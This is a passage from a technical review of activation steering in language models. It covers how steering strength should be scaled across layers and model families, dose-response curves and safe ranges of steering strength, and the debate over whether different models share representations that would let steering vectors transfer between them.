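KL ≈ ½c² vᵀFv,

where F is a matrix that describes how sensitive the output is to a push in each direction. Doubling a small push therefore quadruples the divergence. The formula also makes clear what the norm leaves out. Two vectors of equal length can have very different values of vᵀFv, and so disturb the output by very different amounts.

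Sadeghi and Becker set a limit on side effects based on the gap between class averages. For truthfulness, the limit was 0.0013 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms) in their Llama model and 0.0020 in both Qwen and Gemma. For sentiment, it was 0.0016 in Llama, 0.0024 in Qwen and 0.0028 in Gemma. For each concept, the limits agree within a factor of two, even though the spread of activations differs several hundredfold between the models. This is some evidence that the gap between class averages is a sensible unit across families, at least for small pushes.

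However, KL divergence measures how much steering disturbs a model's output, not whether it has the wanted effect. Raj compared learned steering vectors with random ones that caused the same divergence on unrelated prompts. The learned vectors raised the probability of the intended answer by 12.4 percentage points on average, while the random ones averaged no more than 1.4 points in any model. The measured divergence also depends on the prompts. Sadeghi and Becker measured it only for the next token after neutral sentences, which may be a poor guide to the divergence over a long answer to a difficult request.

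### How much does each feature need?

Even within one layer, where the average norm is the same for every vector, some vectors need much stronger steering than others. Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Look Before You Steer* for the features of sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each dictionary entry is a feature, and researchers can steer with its direction.

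They selected features that were more active on harmful requests than on neutral text and that had a measurable effect on the output. They then steered with each feature at eight positive coefficients from 0.25 to 20 on 100 prompts. A feature's required coefficient is the smallest one that raised the refusal rate by 10 percentage points. At layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, 88 of 100 features reached this threshold, at coefficients from 2 to 10. At layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, 73 of 75 features reached it, but at layer 36 only 54 of 100 did. The keyword test missed many politely worded refusals, so the true required coefficients are probably lower.

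Khan and colleagues wanted to predict these coefficients before any steering. For each feature, they averaged its cosine similarity to its 50 nearest neighbours in the dictionary. Features with a higher average tended to need smaller coefficients, with a rank correlation of −0.29 at layer 20 of the smaller Gemma model and −0.55 at layer 20 of the larger one. This is probably because steering along one feature also steers along its neighbours. In the larger model, the neighbours of easily steered features were about 3.4 times more aligned with refusal than the neighbours of features that were hard to steer.

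The prediction ranks features but gives almost no information about the actual coefficient. The correlation was weaker in Llama-3.1-8B (−0.16 to −0.27, depending on the layer and the measure of crowding), and it vanished in Qwen3-8B among features that responded at all.

Steering at layer 24 of Gemma-2-2B produced broken text over much of the range of coefficients. Khan and colleagues attributed this to activation norms of about 188, against about 75 at layer 22, which they said made the same coefficients act about 2.5 times as strongly. That explanation requires multiplying the coefficient by the norm, which their published formula does not do. Under the formula as published, larger activations would make each coefficient weaker. Multiplying by the norm would make the steering vector 2.5 times longer at layer 24, but it would still be the same fraction of the activation at both layers, so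 relative size cannot explain the breakdown. They did not repeat the test at layer 24 with rescaled coefficients. The layer's position, almost at the end of the network, may have mattered more.

The norms are also uncertain. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen report a norm of 772 for layer 20 of the same model, roughly ten times the figure for layer 22. They included the formatting tokens at the start of the prompt, which might explain the difference.

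### Layers and tokens are part of the dose

The choice of layer changes the effect even when the fraction of the norm stays fixed. Raj steered four models at seven depths, with η fixed at 0.20, and measured how far a vector for one behaviour shifted other behaviours. The average shift was about 0.036 at 42% of the model's depth and between 0.006 and 0.016 at the other six depths.

Researchers often steer at the same relative depth in every model. *Painless Activation Steering* (2025), for example, recommends the middle third of the layers as a default. Raj found the best layers within that range in two Llama models and a Mistral model, at 35% to 52% of the depth. In Qwen2.5-7B, however, the best layers were at 63% to 70%, near or past the end of that range.

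Wu and colleagues tested the habit within one family by steering five Qwen3 models at two-thirds of their depth with a push equal to the norm. The share of concepts that passed their tests varied from 25% to 88% across model sizes. When they chose the layer and strength using separate concepts, the share was 71% to 100%. All five models did best at 80% of their depth, but this is limited support for matching relative depth because the only options were 40%, 60% and 80%. The true optimum could be deeper and could differ between models. Relative depth is a reasonable place to start searching for the best layer, but it doesn't replace the search.

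When several layers are steered, their steering vectors all add to the same residual stream. *CircuitSteer* (2026) steers several layers to stop later ones from undoing the earlier steering. Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, steered every layer of Llama 3.3 70B at the last prompt token and got gibberish at coefficients above 0.4. Over 80 layers, coefficients of 0.4 add up to 32, so the per-layer coefficient makes the total steering look smaller than it is.

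The number of steered layers can itself be used to adjust steering strength. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection*, amplify the model's attention to an instruction at all layers, then check whether the resulting next token was plausible without steering. If it was not, they halve the number of steered layers and try again. However, *Nudging Hidden States* (2026) found that accuracy in an audio-language model rose and fell irregularly as the number of steered layers increased.

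The number of steered tokens matters at least as much. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares vectors trained to act on every token with vectors trained to act on only four prompt tokens. In Qwen2.5-32B, steering every token cut accuracy on a small mathematics test from 97% to 6.6%, while steering four tokens cut it to 78.2%. The vectors themselves also differed, so the comparison does not isolate the number of tokens, but it does show that a coefficient means little unless the paper also states which tokens it applies to.

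### Is there a scaling rule?

Steering lacks a rule like maximal update parametrization (μP), which developers use to train models of different widths. μP sets the initial weights and learning rates of each part of a network according to its width, so that a training step changes the activations by a similar amount in narrow and wide models. A developer can then find the best learning rate on a small model and reuse it on a wide one, as *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?* (2026) describes.

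Researchers have tested and extended the rule. *Robust Layerwise Scaling Rules by Proper Weight Decay Tuning* (2025) transferred both the learning rate and the weight decay (a setting that keeps weights small) from a model of width 256 to wider ones. *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (2025) also covers depth, batch size and training length. The rule is based on the idea that two models close enough to the same infinitely large model should behave alike.

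Bao and colleagues come closest to applying this to steering. They use the same theory to train a vector and its coefficient together, starting the coefficient at a value proportional to the square root of the width. If the stream's entries stay the same size as the width grows, its norm also grows with the square root of the width, so the coefficient starts at a constant fraction of the norm. Doubling the width from 4,096 to 8,192 would multiply the starting coefficient by 1.41. The rule covers only the start of training, and researchers still have to tune the constant of proportionality for each model and layer.

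Real models do not follow the square-root pattern closely enough for developers to use it to set the strength of a finished vector. The Gemma-3 and Qwen-3 models in the multilingual study both have a width of 2,560, yet their steering vectors differ in length by a factor of about nine. Within the Qwen3 series, Wu and colleagues found that the norm of the residual stream rises and falls irregularly with model size. μP works because developers build every model in a series to follow it, but the models in a released family are trained separately and may differ in much more than width.

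No comparable rule for the strength of a finished steering vector appears to have been published, and Bao and colleagues list the problem as future work.

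## How does behaviour change as steering gets stronger?

Since no rule predicts the right strength for a new model, researchers have to try several strengths and plot what happens. Pharmacologists do the same with drugs, and they often describe the resulting dose-response curve with the Hill equation, also known as the sigmoid Emax model:

E(D) = E₀ + Emax · Dⁿ / (Dⁿ + D₅₀ⁿ)

Here D is the dose and E(D) is the effect. E₀ is the baseline effect at zero dose, and Emax is the largest change the treatment can produce. The half-effect dose, D₅₀, produces half of Emax. The slope n controls how abruptly the effect sets in. Going from 10% to 90% of Emax takes an 81-fold increase in dose when n = 1, but only a threefold increase when n = 4. The receptor formula from the TGN1412 case is the same equation with n = 1, E₀ = 0 and Emax = 1.

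Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by Dⁿ gives

Dⁿ / (Dⁿ + D₅₀ⁿ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−n(ln D − ln D₅₀))),

which is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), applied to the logarithm of the dose. Steering theories usually predict a curve that is logistic in the dose itself. This suits steering better, because a coefficient can be zero or negative and then has no logarithm. The half-effect dose means the same thing in both versions, but the slopes are not interchangeable.

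In *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, Pinto (2026) fitted four-parameter curves of this kind to six models steered on refusal, separately for ordinary chat and for agents using tools. In the usable fits, the maximum effects in the two settings agreed to within 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the half-effect doses often differed. As an agent, Gemma-3-12B needed only 62% of its chat dose, while Llama-3.1-8B needed about 21% more than in chat. The increase for Llama is less certain because its confidence interval includes zero under a stricter fitting rule.

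A comparison at one dose can't reveal such a shift. In one set of runs with Qwen2.5-7B, the effect on the agent was ten times the effect in chat at one dose and 0.8 times at another, so a researcher who tested only one dose could have concluded that steering affects agents far more than chat, or slightly less. The half-effect doses in chat varied 479-fold across the usable fits. Dividing them by the norm of the residual stream reduced this to 22-fold, so norm matching removes much, but not all, of the difference between models.

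### A theory of steering strength

Taimeskhanov and colleagues derived the shape of the curve from a deliberately simple model of language. The vocabulary is divided into separate concepts, and each prompt contains tokens from only one of them. A token is more likely after a prompt about its own concept than after any other prompt. The language model has learned these probabilities perfectly, and it computes its output by multiplying a single vector by a matrix, with no further layers or normalisation. Real models violate all of these assumptions, but in return the effect of steering has an exact formula:

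p_α(z) ∝ p(z) · e^(αM(z))

M(z) is the average log-probability of token z after prompts with the target concept, minus its average after the contrasting prompts. Steering multiplies each token's probability by e^(αM(z)), then rescales the probabilities to sum to one.

In an invented example with three tokens, the target concept is joy. "Ecstatic" has M = 2, "glad" has M = 1, and the unrelated word "table" has M = 0.

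| Strength α | "ecstatic" | "glad" | "table" | Joy in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 9% | 90% | 10% |
| 1 | 6% | 20% | 74% | 26% |
| 3 | 60% | 27% | 13% | 87% |
| 5 | 94% | 6% | under 1% | over 99% |

The probability of "glad" first rises and then falls, even though the word belongs to the target concept. As steering gets stronger, a token gains probability only while its M is above the average M of the tokens the model is likely to write, and steering raises that average. The tokens with the highest M therefore keep rising, those with the lowest keep falling, and every other token peaks at some strength. Tokens outside the target concept peak before those inside it.

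As steering gets stronger, the total probability p of the target concept always rises along an S-shaped curve. Its log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), grow at a rate equal to the average M inside the concept minus the average M outside it. If this gap stayed constant, the curve would be exactly logistic. Both the gap and the starting odds depend on the prompt, so the same strength can fall on the flat part of the curve for one prompt and the steep part for another.

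Taimeskhanov and colleagues measured damage by cross-entropy, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. Near zero strength, the increase is approximately

ΔCE ≈ ½Vα²,

where V is the variance of M over the tokens the model is likely to write, averaged over prompts. There is no term proportional to α because a perfectly trained model is already at the minimum, where the curve is flat. The benefit, by contrast, grows in proportion to α at first. Halving a small dose therefore halves the benefit but cuts the damage to a quarter, which is a good argument for gentle steering. The result concerns average prediction over the training data, so steering could still improve performance on a particular task.

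The theory's account of extremely strong steering applies to real transformers. The added vector αv becomes much longer than the original stream and anything later layers can add to it, so only the direction of v remains after the final normalisation. The model then predicts the same next token whatever the prompt, and the damage levels off because increasing α further barely changes the output.

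### The tests on eleven models

Taimeskhanov and colleagues then tested the theory on eleven models, from a one-layer network with 9 million parameters to Qwen3-8B, using twelve concepts such as joy, lying and mathematics. For each model and concept, they examined the most likely tokens at very high steering strength. As the theory predicts, most of these tokens had peaked in probability at a lower strength, while a few kept rising. They also measured cross-entropy on a million tokens of web text. In every model, the plot of cross-entropy against steering strength was U-shaped around zero and flattened at the extremes.

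The S-shape held up less well, and they describe this prediction as true more often than false. At each strength, they sampled 32 responses to each of 12 prompts, and Gemma 3 12B judged whether the concept was present. Curves were erratic when they steered early layers, less consistent in Llama 2, and less clean for difficult concepts such as lying. In some cases, the steered model produced strings of punctuation over part of the range of strengths, and the concept score dropped.

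An odd dose-response curve can reflect a problem with the measurement instead of the model, as it did in at least one case. As Gemma 3 1B was steered more strongly towards malice, its malice score rose early, dipped and rose again. The early rise came from text that was merely gloomy but that the judge had counted as malicious. A more precise instruction to the judge removed most of that rise.

*Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) found that individual responses near the threshold were mostly either on topic or completely derailed. A smooth average curve may therefore mean that the model fails more often as steering gets stronger, not that its responses get gradually worse.

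### Why the same dose can do little or a lot

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, arrived at an S-shape from a different direction. They treat a model as holding a degree of belief in a concept, for example that it should answer as a certain persona. Steering changes the belief the model starts with, and examples in the prompt add evidence. The two effects add up in log-odds:

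ln(p/(1 − p)) = b + aα + γNᵏ

Here p is the probability of an answer that fits the concept, b is the starting log-odds, and a is the model's sensitivity to the steering strength α. N is the number of examples in the prompt. The constants γ and k determine how much evidence the examples add, and k is below 1 because each new example adds less than the one before.

Suppose a dose adds 2 to the log-odds. A model that gives the answer 1% of the time will now give it 7% of the time. Starting from 27%, the same dose takes it to 73%, and starting from 98% it adds less than two points. The model tips over, meaning that p passes 50%, at a strength of

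α = −(b + γNᵏ)/a.

Two models that are equally sensitive to steering can need very different steering strengths because one starts further from the point where its behaviour changes sharply. A strength that seems harmless on short prompts may also have a large effect on long prompts that already push the model toward the same behaviour.

To test the equation, Bigelow and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B whether it would say statements typical of five personas that models rarely adopt by default. They varied the number of examples from 0 to 128 and the steering strength from −10 to 10. They fitted the equation only where steering worked, which was within ±3 for three personas and ±1.5 for the other two. For strengths left out of the fitting, predicted and measured probabilities had a correlation of 0.98.

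| Test | Correlation on held-out data |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, five personas | 0.98 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, five personas | 0.98 |
| Gemma-2-9B, five personas | 0.97 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.98 |
| Sentiment labels with swapped meanings | 0.96 |
| Traits the model already tends to show | 0.87 |

This is an impressive fit for four constants, but the constants come from each model's own behaviour, and the held-out strengths fall within the range used for fitting. The results suggest that the curve has a similar shape across models, but they don't provide a way to predict a new model's constants. Bigelow and colleagues also mention models, such as phi-4-mini, in which steering had no clear effect.

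The equation fails outside the fitted range. At large strengths, the share of persona-matching answers went back to 50%, even after many examples. The matching answer was "yes" for half of the questions and "no" for the other half, so a model whose answers didn't depend on the question would match half the time. The result is consistent with Taimeskhanov and colleagues' prediction that the output stops depending on the prompt at extreme strengths.

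### From an S to an inverted U

Experiments that rate whole responses often find a differently shaped curve. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, including personality traits, professions, famous people and formatting habits. They used coefficients from 1 to 20, and GPT-4.1 scored each response from 0 to 100 for the trait, for coherence and for relevance to the question. The trait score typically rose, peaked at a low or moderate coefficient and then fell, forming an inverted U. A minority of behaviours, mostly formatting habits, benefited from stronger steering. Coherence and relevance kept falling as the coefficient increased. Coherence averaged 49 across the steered responses, compared with about 88 when they prompted the model for the behaviour instead of steering it.

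The S-shaped and inverted-U curves are compatible because the studies measured different things. Taimeskhanov and colleagues told their judge to count any word linked to the concept, even in text that made no sense, so a response that repeats "happiness" forty times passes. Bas and Novak's judge rated how well a response displayed a trait, and broken text shows little of any trait. Khan and colleagues removed broken responses before scoring, as did Pinto, so their curves describe only the remaining responses.

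Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, separate the two parts explicitly. They write the probability of a good answer that shows the concept as

P(valid answer) × P(concept, given a valid answer).

In Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, the log-odds of the concept rose roughly linearly with steering strength, then flattened. The log-odds of a valid answer peaked near zero strength and fell in both directions. Multiplying a rising curve by a falling one gives an inverted U. Scaling up LoRA edits and direct weight changes produced similar shapes, so weight edits also have a dose-response curve.

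They attribute the decline to strong steering moving activations outside the limited region where they normally stay, which is the only region the later layers have learned to handle. Raval, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Curveball Steering*, found signs that this region is curved, and more so for some concepts than for others. Steering in a straight line might therefore take activations out of the region sooner for some concepts, which would help explain why tolerance varies so much.

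Fitting an S-curve to data shaped like an inverted U can produce a meaningless half-effect dose. In one of Pinto's tests, the effect on an OLMo-2-7B agent rose to 0.995 at a dose of 30, then dropped to about zero at 43 as the output became incoherent. The fitted curve sloped downwards and put the half-effect dose at 37, after the peak. Pinto excluded the result, which would otherwise have been the study's largest increase in half-effect dose, apart from those due to differences in units.

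Some traits fit neither shape. Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, steered a Qwen 3.5 agent towards five traits. Autonomy and deference followed an inverted U. Two other traits did not appear at any strength, and steering only suppressed what the agent was already doing. Steering towards eagerness to use tools had the opposite effect at a strength of 2, raising the share of tasks without any tool call from 38% to 58%. At a strength of 3, this share fell to 26%, and the agent made about three times as many calls as it did without steering. Yap tested only a few strengths, so the exact shape is uncertain, but stopping at 2 would have missed the improvement at 3.

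### The safe range

Finding a safe range of steering strengths requires dose-response curves for both the benefit and the damage. The safe range includes the strengths that produce the wanted effect while keeping the damage within a set limit, like a drug's therapeutic window.

This range can differ between models with the same half-effect dose. For example, two hypothetical models share a benefit curve with a half-effect dose of 4, but model A produces coherent text half of the time at a dose of 10 and model B at a dose of 6. The calculation uses logistic curves and assumes that the trait and coherence are independent.

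| Dose | Shows the trait (both models) | Coherent, A | Both, A | Coherent, B | Both, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12% | 100% | 12% | 98% | 12% |
| 4 | 50% | 100% | 50% | 88% | 44% |
| 6 | 88% | 98% | 86% | 50% | 44% |
| 8 | 98% | 88% | 86% | 12% | 12% |
| 10 | 100% | 50% | 50% | 2% | 2% |

Suppose the trait must appear in at least 80% of responses and at least 90% must be coherent. Both models need a dose of at least 5.4 to show the trait that often. Model A stays coherent enough up to a dose of 7.8, so doses from 5.4 to 7.8 meet both conditions. Model B stays coherent enough only up to 3.8, so no dose meets both.

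A shallower slope can also narrow the range of usable doses, even if two models break down at the same dose. For example, if both models follow Hill curves with a half-effect dose of 10 and have a damage limit of 30, the one with slope n = 4 reaches 99% of its maximum effect by the limit, but the one with n = 1 reaches only 75%. A lower maximum effect narrows the range too.

Real models differ in this way. *Model vs. User* (2026), which steered models between competing values, found that coherence had already declined at a coefficient of 2 in a Qwen model. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it dropped sharply between 3 and 4. In the 70-billion-parameter version, it declined more gradually and was severely damaged at 5. Some of these differences may come from the units of the coefficient.

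However, units can't explain the differences within a single model. At a coefficient of 4, the smaller Llama model kept a coherence score of 91 when steered towards one value but fell to 28.5 when steered towards the opposing one. Raising the coefficient to 5 in the opposing direction barely changed the steering effect (from −0.33 to −0.35) but cut coherence to 11.6. Yap likewise found that a large push towards tool use left most of the output intact, while a push towards deference that was somewhat smaller relative to the size of the activations destroyed it. Researchers therefore need to find the safe range separately for each vector in each model.

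The range of useful steering strengths can also be hard to find or may not exist. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) steered a model towards seven types of question. For five, the wanted type became more common while the text stayed fluent, at least up to a point. This pattern was less clear for the other two.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues propose a two-step rule for choosing the steering strength. The researcher first finds the largest strength that can be used before the model clearly degenerates, for instance by putting nearly all probability on a few tokens or ignoring the prompt. Among strengths up to that maximum, the researcher then picks the one at which the concept is strongest, while keeping the loss of quality within a set limit. The rule narrows the range of strengths, but the researcher still has to search within it.

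Two papers choose the steering strength by requiring a minimum level of coherence, but they set that minimum differently. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) looked for the highest trait score with a coherence score of at least 75, testing strengths from 1 to 5 in whole steps and then in steps of 0.1 around the best value. It used only five questions for each setting in the first search, which seems few for such fine steps. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) required a Llama model with 70 billion parameters to keep at least 90% of its unsteered coherence. The "best" strengths in the two papers therefore meet different criteria, and a strength reported without its coherence requirement is hard to reuse.

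*Steer Like the LLM* (2026) instead holds the damage constant. It finds the strength at which each method reaches the same coherence, then compares how strongly the trait appears. This makes the comparison fairer, and the same approach would work for comparing a translated vector with a native one. The search repeatedly halves the range of possible strengths, so it is reliable only if coherence falls steadily as strength rises. It could settle on the wrong strength in a case like Yap's tool-use result, where the output was worse at 2 than at 3.

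## Do different models represent concepts in the same way?

A translated vector will not work at any strength if the receiving model has no matching direction. Researchers have made several claims about how similar two models' internal representations are, listed here from weakest to strongest.

| Claim | Usual test | What it offers for transfer |
|---|---|---|
| The models contain similar features | Look for features that are active on the same texts | A shared list of concepts |
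| The models treat the same texts as similar | Compare the models' tables of similarities | A hint that an alignment map may exist |
| One model's activations are a linear function of the other's | Fit an alignment map and test it on new texts | A way to translate vectors and probes |
| Matching directions cause the same behaviour | Steer the receiver with a translated vector | Transfer of steering |

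Transferring a steering vector requires matching directions to cause the same behaviour. Most of the published evidence supports only the weaker claims.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

The best-known claim, made by Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, is that neural networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on one shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, with texts and images as shadows of the same world. One of their reasons is that fewer representations work for a model that has to solve many tasks. Another is that a larger model is more likely to find the best one.

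Since two models do not share coordinates, researchers compute how similar each pair of inputs is within one model,

K(i, j) = h_i · h_j,

do the same in the other model, and compare the two tables. To compare a language model with a vision model, they give one the captions and the other the matching pictures.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) works much like a correlation between the two tables:

CKA = ⟨K̄_A, K̄_B⟩ / (‖K̄_A‖ ‖K̄_B‖)

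K̄ is the table after subtracting row and column averages, and ⟨ , ⟩ multiplies two tables entry by entry and sums the results. A score of 1 means the centred tables are the same up to a constant factor.

The other common measure counts shared nearest neighbours and ignores how large the similarities are. For each input, it takes the k closest other inputs in each model and computes the fraction that both models have in common:

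overlap = average over all inputs i of |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

If a caption has ten nearest neighbours in each model and four are the same, its score is 0.4.

Neither measure changes when a researcher rotates all of a model's activations or multiplies them by a constant. This makes both suitable for comparing separately trained models, but it also means that neither can be used to determine how long a steering vector should be. Two models could score a perfect 1 and still need steering vectors whose lengths differ by a factor of several hundred.

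Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those able to solve more tasks represented images more similarly to one another. They also compared language models with vision models on captioned images from Wikipedia. The better a language model predicted text, the more often the captions it represented as similar belonged to images that the vision models represented as similar.

### How much similarity is chance?

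Two unrelated models score above zero on similarity measures, and this chance score can depend on their size. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that the chance level of CKA grows roughly in proportion to d/n, the model's width divided by the number of inputs. This ratio reached 8 among the models they re-examined. The chance level of neighbour overlap does not depend on width. It is k/(n − 1) for k neighbours, or about 0.01 for ten neighbours among 1,024 inputs.

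Depth also inflates the scores, because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two models with 32 layers each give 1,024 comparisons, and the more comparisons there are, the higher the top score tends to be by chance. Larger models are usually wider and deeper, so their scores can rise even if their representations are no more similar.

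To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures. They then repeated the whole analysis, including the search for the best pair of layers, many times. If τ is roughly the score that only 5% of the shuffled runs exceed, the calibrated score is

max(0, (score − τ) / (1 − τ)).

Calibration turns a raw score of 0.4 with τ = 0.3 into 0.14. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, it lowered the correlation between CKA and language ability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models converge on which inputs are close to each other, but not on the overall geometry. They called this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis and presented it as a refinement of the Platonic one.

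### Coarse and fine similarity

*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) also questioned the neighbour evidence. Ten neighbours among 1,024 inputs are roughly the closest 1%, so two models can share neighbours just because both group cars with cars. When the researchers enlarged the collection to 15 million images and captions, the ten nearest neighbours became much closer matches, and the overlap between a language model and a vision model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. The overlap stayed stable when they counted the closest 1% at every size. They concluded that the two kinds of model share broad categories but arrange the details differently. They also found that recent language models with better reasoning scores no longer moved closer to vision models.

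Their comparison group, pairs of models of the same kind, is more relevant to steering. These pairs, such as the OpenLlama models with 3 and 13 billion parameters, kept an overlap of 0.35 to 0.62 in the enlarged collections. Koepke and colleagues also gave six language models from different families captions of images from the same category. The similarities between these captions ranked almost identically across the models, with rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. Two language models that read the same text therefore have far more similar representations than a language model and a vision model do.

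The dispute is partly about what to look for. Phillip Isola, the senior author of the original paper, argues in Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) that science should look for "the universals" and that differences between models explain less. Alexei Efros, a co-author of the critique, objects that the Wikipedia captions and images contain very similar information by design, unlike most data. Focusing on universals is risky when transferring a safety intervention, because a single concept that fails to match can make the intervention useless.

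### The defenders' replies

One reply is that poor captions hide the trend. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) compared 21 language models with a vision model. With short, noisy Wikipedia captions, the correlation between a language model's similarity to the vision model and its score on the MMLU knowledge test was 0.46. The correlation rose to 0.66 with detailed captions written by people, and was 0.59 when a model summarised those captions to about a tenth of their length. Scores on school mathematics problems did not correlate significantly with similarity.

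Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* that calibration can itself remove a trend. The highest score across layers that would be expected by chance grows with the number of dimensions a model effectively uses, so calibration can lower the scores of larger models too much. In the LLaMA-1 series, it changed the correlation between score and model size from 0.68 to −0.85. When they compared fixed layers instead of searching for the best pair, calibrated CKA still rose with the size of the language model. They therefore consider it an open question whether the overall geometry converges.

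Shi and colleagues also attribute at least part of the collapse in neighbour overlap to the test becoming stricter, because the ten nearest neighbours lie closer together in a larger collection. Koepke and colleagues describe the measure the same way. The two groups disagree mainly about whether agreement on coarse structure should count as convergence.

Another reply, *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026), separates which inputs are related from how far apart they are. It linked all the inputs in each model with a minimum spanning tree, the shortest possible network that connects them. More capable vision and language models shared more of these connections, which suggested agreement beyond local neighbourhoods. When the distances also had to match, the similarity dropped and the trend flattened. However, Shi and colleagues found that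 about 88% of the shared connections joined an input to its nearest neighbour, so the tree adds little to the neighbour measure.

A neighbour overlap of 1 does not guarantee that a linear map can align two models, because a nonlinear distortion can change every distance while keeping the distances in the same order. CKA scores can be determined by a few dominant directions. In the vision–language comparison by Koepke and colleagues, three directions of variation carried 80% of CKA's weight. Two models could therefore represent a concept such as refusal very differently with little effect on CKA, if the concept accounts for little of the total variation.

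### From shared features to a linear map

If two models had identical tables of similarities, a rotation would turn one model's activations into the other's. Real tables match only partly, so researchers have to test directly for a linear relation. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (Bello, Das and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to expect such a relation between models that share a tokenizer and training data.

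They assume a universal list of features, each of which is a vector in a shared space with more dimensions than either model. The matrix W holds these vectors as its rows. A text x activates a few of the features, with strengths c(x), and each model contains a projection of the result:

h_S = P_Sᵀ Wᵀ c(x) + b_S (source)

h_R = P_Rᵀ Wᵀ c(x) + b_R (receiver)

Both lines contain the same term, Wᵀc(x). Undoing the source's projection and applying the receiver's gives the alignment map:

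h_R ≈ A h_S + p, with A = P_Rᵀ(P_Sᵀ)⁺

The symbol ⁺ marks the pseudoinverse, the nearest substitute for an inverse when a matrix has none, and p is a constant vector.

The derivation requires both models to activate the same features equally strongly on every text. If the strengths differed by the same factor for all features, the matrix A could account for it. But if the receiver activates one feature twice as strongly as the source and another half as strongly, a single matrix generally cannot correct each feature separately, because there are far more features than dimensions.

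The source must also retain everything the receiver uses. Each projection discards part of the shared space, and the pseudoinverse cannot restore what the source lost. This is a particular concern when the source is small, because a larger receiver may represent distinctions that the source never learned.

In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) tested how much a linear map between two models' activations preserves. They ran text through the early layers of one model, mapped the resulting activations into a second model, and used its later layers to predict the next token. The loss measures the error in these predictions.

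| First model → second model | Loss when joined | First model alone | Second model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small → medium | 3.08 | 3.07 | 2.77 |
| GPT-2 medium → small | 3.35 | 2.77 | 3.07 |
| Gemma-2 2B → 9B | 3.28 | 2.52 | 2.36 |
| Gemma-2 9B → 2B | 2.73 | 2.36 | 2.52 |

The joined models still predict text, which would be impossible without a substantial linear relation, but the relation is far from complete. Mapping from the smaller Gemma model to the larger one gave worse predictions than either model alone. When Chen and colleagues translated a whole SAE in the same direction, it left up to 42% of the variance in the larger model's activations unexplained. This is partly because a map from a narrow model can reach only some of the directions in a wider one.

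Models in the same family do not always have similar geometry at every stage. Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, compared token embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer. They measured the similarities among 20,000 tokens in each model, and these correlated strongly between most models within the GPT-2 and Llama 3 families. Some larger Llama models use separate vectors for reading and predicting tokens, and in those models only the predicting vectors matched. The Gemma 2 models had low similarity, even though they share a tokenizer. A linear map still preserves much of what the Gemma 2 models need for prediction, so embeddings are evidently an imperfect guide to later layers.

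### The test on two feature dictionaries

Bello and colleagues also tested their theory on SAEs for the two smaller Gemma 2 models. Each SAE has 16,384 features, and the feature vectors form a 16,384 × 2,304 matrix for the 2B model and a 16,384 × 3,584 matrix for the 9B model. The researchers used linear regression to predict the 2B matrix from the 9B matrix. The errors had a norm (the square root of the sum of their squares) of about 114. Random matrices of the same size gave much larger errors, and the researchers called the result strong evidence of a linear relation.

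An error of 114 is hard to interpret without the norm of the table itself. Suppose that every feature vector has length one. This is a common convention, although Bello and colleagues do not say whether it holds for these SAEs. The 2B table then has a norm of √16,384 = 128, and the regression explains only

1 − (114/128)² ≈ 21%

of its squared norm. Unrelated random vectors would do about as well. With 3,584 columns available to fit 16,384 rows, a regression explains 3,584/16,384 ≈ 22% by chance, which leaves an error of

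128 × √(1 − 0.219) ≈ 113.

On this assumption, the reported fit is no better than chance.

The errors for random matrices could be much larger because of the matrices' scale, which the paper does not report. If the random entries had a standard deviation of one, the table to be predicted would have a norm of 6,144 instead of 128. The error would then be about 5,430, although the regression would still explain the same 22%. Shuffling the rows of the 9B table would have been a fairer control, because it keeps the scale and changes only how the rows are paired.

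A chance-level result would not refute the hypothesis either. The regression pairs the two SAEs' features by their position in each SAE. Nothing makes separately trained SAEs learn features in the same order, so the pairing is probably close to random even if both models contain identical features. The test assumes the orders agree, although the theory doesn't require this. A better test would first match features by the texts on which they are active, then fit the map on some pairs and check it on others. The steering experiment in the same paper doesn't depend on this regression and is separate evidence.

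### Shared and model-specific features

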